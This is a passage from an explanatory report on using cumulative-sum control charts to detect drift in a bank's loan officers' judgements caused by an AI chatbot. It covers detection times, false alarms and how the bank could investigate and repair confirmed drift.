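In a hypothetical example, k is 0.5, h is 4, and z is 0.3, −0.8, 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 0.7, 1.8 and 1.1 over eight quarters. S stays at 0 for two quarters, then rises to 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 2.6, 3.9 and 4.5, so the alarm sounds in the eighth quarter, although no single value of z comes near 3. S was last at 0 in the second quarter, which suggests that the shift began in the third. The bank can look up that quarter in its log of chatbot versions.

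The standard deviation in this formula is that of the quarterly average, which varies much less than the officers' opinions do. With sixty officers, ten control questions and a random error of 10 points in each answer, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points from these errors alone. Headlines and moods that affect everyone at once will raise it, perhaps to 1 point. The chart can therefore detect much smaller movements than the comparison groups could, but it can't show whether the chatbot caused them.

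The time until the alarm depends heavily on the size of the shift. The table uses average waiting times from *XCHART Statement*, a documentation page for the statistical software SAS.

| Steady shift, in standard deviations | Average number of measurements until the alarm | If quarterly | If monthly and equally precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77 | 19 years | 6.4 years |
| 0.5 | 27 | 6.7 years | 2.2 years |
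| 0.75 | 13 | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 8.4 | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 years | 5 months |
| 0 (false alarm) | 335 | 84 years | 28 years |

Detecting a shift of one standard deviation thus takes eight or nine measurements, or about two years of quarterly sessions. An ordinary control chart would take an average of 44 measurements, or eleven years, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook.

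These figures assume that the whole shift happens at once. If views instead move by 0.25 standard deviations per quarter, then ignoring noise, the alarm comes after about two years, when the total shift has reached two standard deviations. At 0.1 standard deviations per quarter, it comes after about three and a half years.

#### False alarms

A bank would run five sums at once. It needs two for the mean, which can move up or down, and one each for dispersion, distance and range of evidence. If each sum gives a false alarm every 84 years on average and the five are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is about one in four.

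The baseline can also be wrong. If the bank estimates the baseline average from only eight quarters, it will typically be off by about a third of a standard deviation. An error of that size in the unlucky direction looks like a small permanent shift and cuts the average time to a false alarm from 84 years to about 12.

Repeated answers from the same people cause a further problem, because each quarter's value tends to resemble the last. In an example from Bourazas, false alarms should come every 200 measurements on average, but they come every 38 if successive values correlate at 0.5. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous one and chart only the prediction errors. That restores the false alarm rate, but the predictions also adjust to any real shift, so the errors show only part of it. By a rough calculation, a shift of one standard deviation would then take about twenty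 measurements to flag at that correlation, instead of eight.

Raising the alarm threshold h also reduces false alarms, but real shifts then take longer to detect. With h = 5, the same documentation gives an average of 931 measurements until a false alarm and 10.4 until the alarm for a real shift of one standard deviation.

#### Measuring more often

Monthly sessions would detect a one-standard-deviation shift sooner, in about eight months, but would take three times as much of the officers' time. The bank could instead question a different twenty of the sixty officers each month and compare each officer with her own earlier answers, which would take no more time than the quarterly sessions. Each monthly average would be noisier, but the alarm would still come after about ten months if the effects of shared moods and headlines fade within a month. If those effects last longer, they will disturb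 successive months in the same way, and false alarms will become more common.

When the bank has reason to expect a change, for instance after the vendor replaces the model, it can make the chart temporarily more sensitive by restarting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. According to the online textbook, with h = 5 this head start shortens the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

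### What an alarm should set off

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and the most likely explanations are ordinary. Ten new officers may have joined the panel, someone may have reworded a question, or the person who checks for relevant news may have missed some. If none of these explains the alarm, the bank should ask a fresh set of control questions within a few weeks, and have outsiders without an assistant read the same files. It can then compare the estimated start of the shift with the dates of changes to the chatbot, and run the tests that distinguish a shift caused by a shared source from one caused by shared evidence.

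The investigators should not rely on the chatbot the officers use. If it wrote the control questions or summarizes the results, its lean could hide the drift they are looking for. Using another vendor's model is only a partial solution. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that combining AI judges from different model families did not by itself make their errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that the best model for checking another's verdicts depends on the type of bias. Ordinary software can calculate the cumulative sums, but people should choose the questions and interpret the results. If a model classifies the reasons officers give, a person should check a sample of its classifications.

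It also helps to decide in advance who must act on an alarm. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organizations with evidence of a noise problem don't want to examine it, partly because it makes people look bad. A committee that reports to the head of credit may be just as reluctant to say that the department's judgement has drifted.

If the investigation confirms drift, the bank should reopen some of the decisions made since the shift began, starting with large loans that it can still change and where the chatbot's lean could have changed the outcome. Officers who haven't seen the original decisions could judge a sample of these files without the chatbot. If they reach the same conclusions, the drift has probably done little damage so far. If they often disagree, the bank can use the rate of disagreement to estimate how many decisions to review.

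The bank shouldn't simply switch the chatbot off. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift isn't inherently harmful. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players, in which AI feedback improved individual play but made players' openings more similar. If the officers' new view turns out to be better, the bank can adopt it officially and record the evidence. If nobody finds evidence for it, the bank should give the old estimate at least equal weight until someone does.

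The right repair depends on the cause. If a line in the system prompt or a batch of AI-drafted documents has skewed the chatbot's answers, the bank can remove it and rerun its audit of the chatbot. If officers rely too much on a chatbot that hasn't changed, the bank can pool their unaided estimates and add the chatbot's answer afterwards. Ordering officers to disagree more would increase the dispersion of their estimates without adding knowledge.

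In a model of firms that learn from a common source, *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) found that firms that copy the leaders quickly lose their variety, while firms that draw on a shared stock of practices but evaluate them locally preserve it. This supports keeping local judgement, although the model concerns whole firms, not officers within one. Applying the finding to a bank would mean letting the chatbot list the options and risks for a restaurant loan, but having an officer who knows the restaurant estimate the probability of default.
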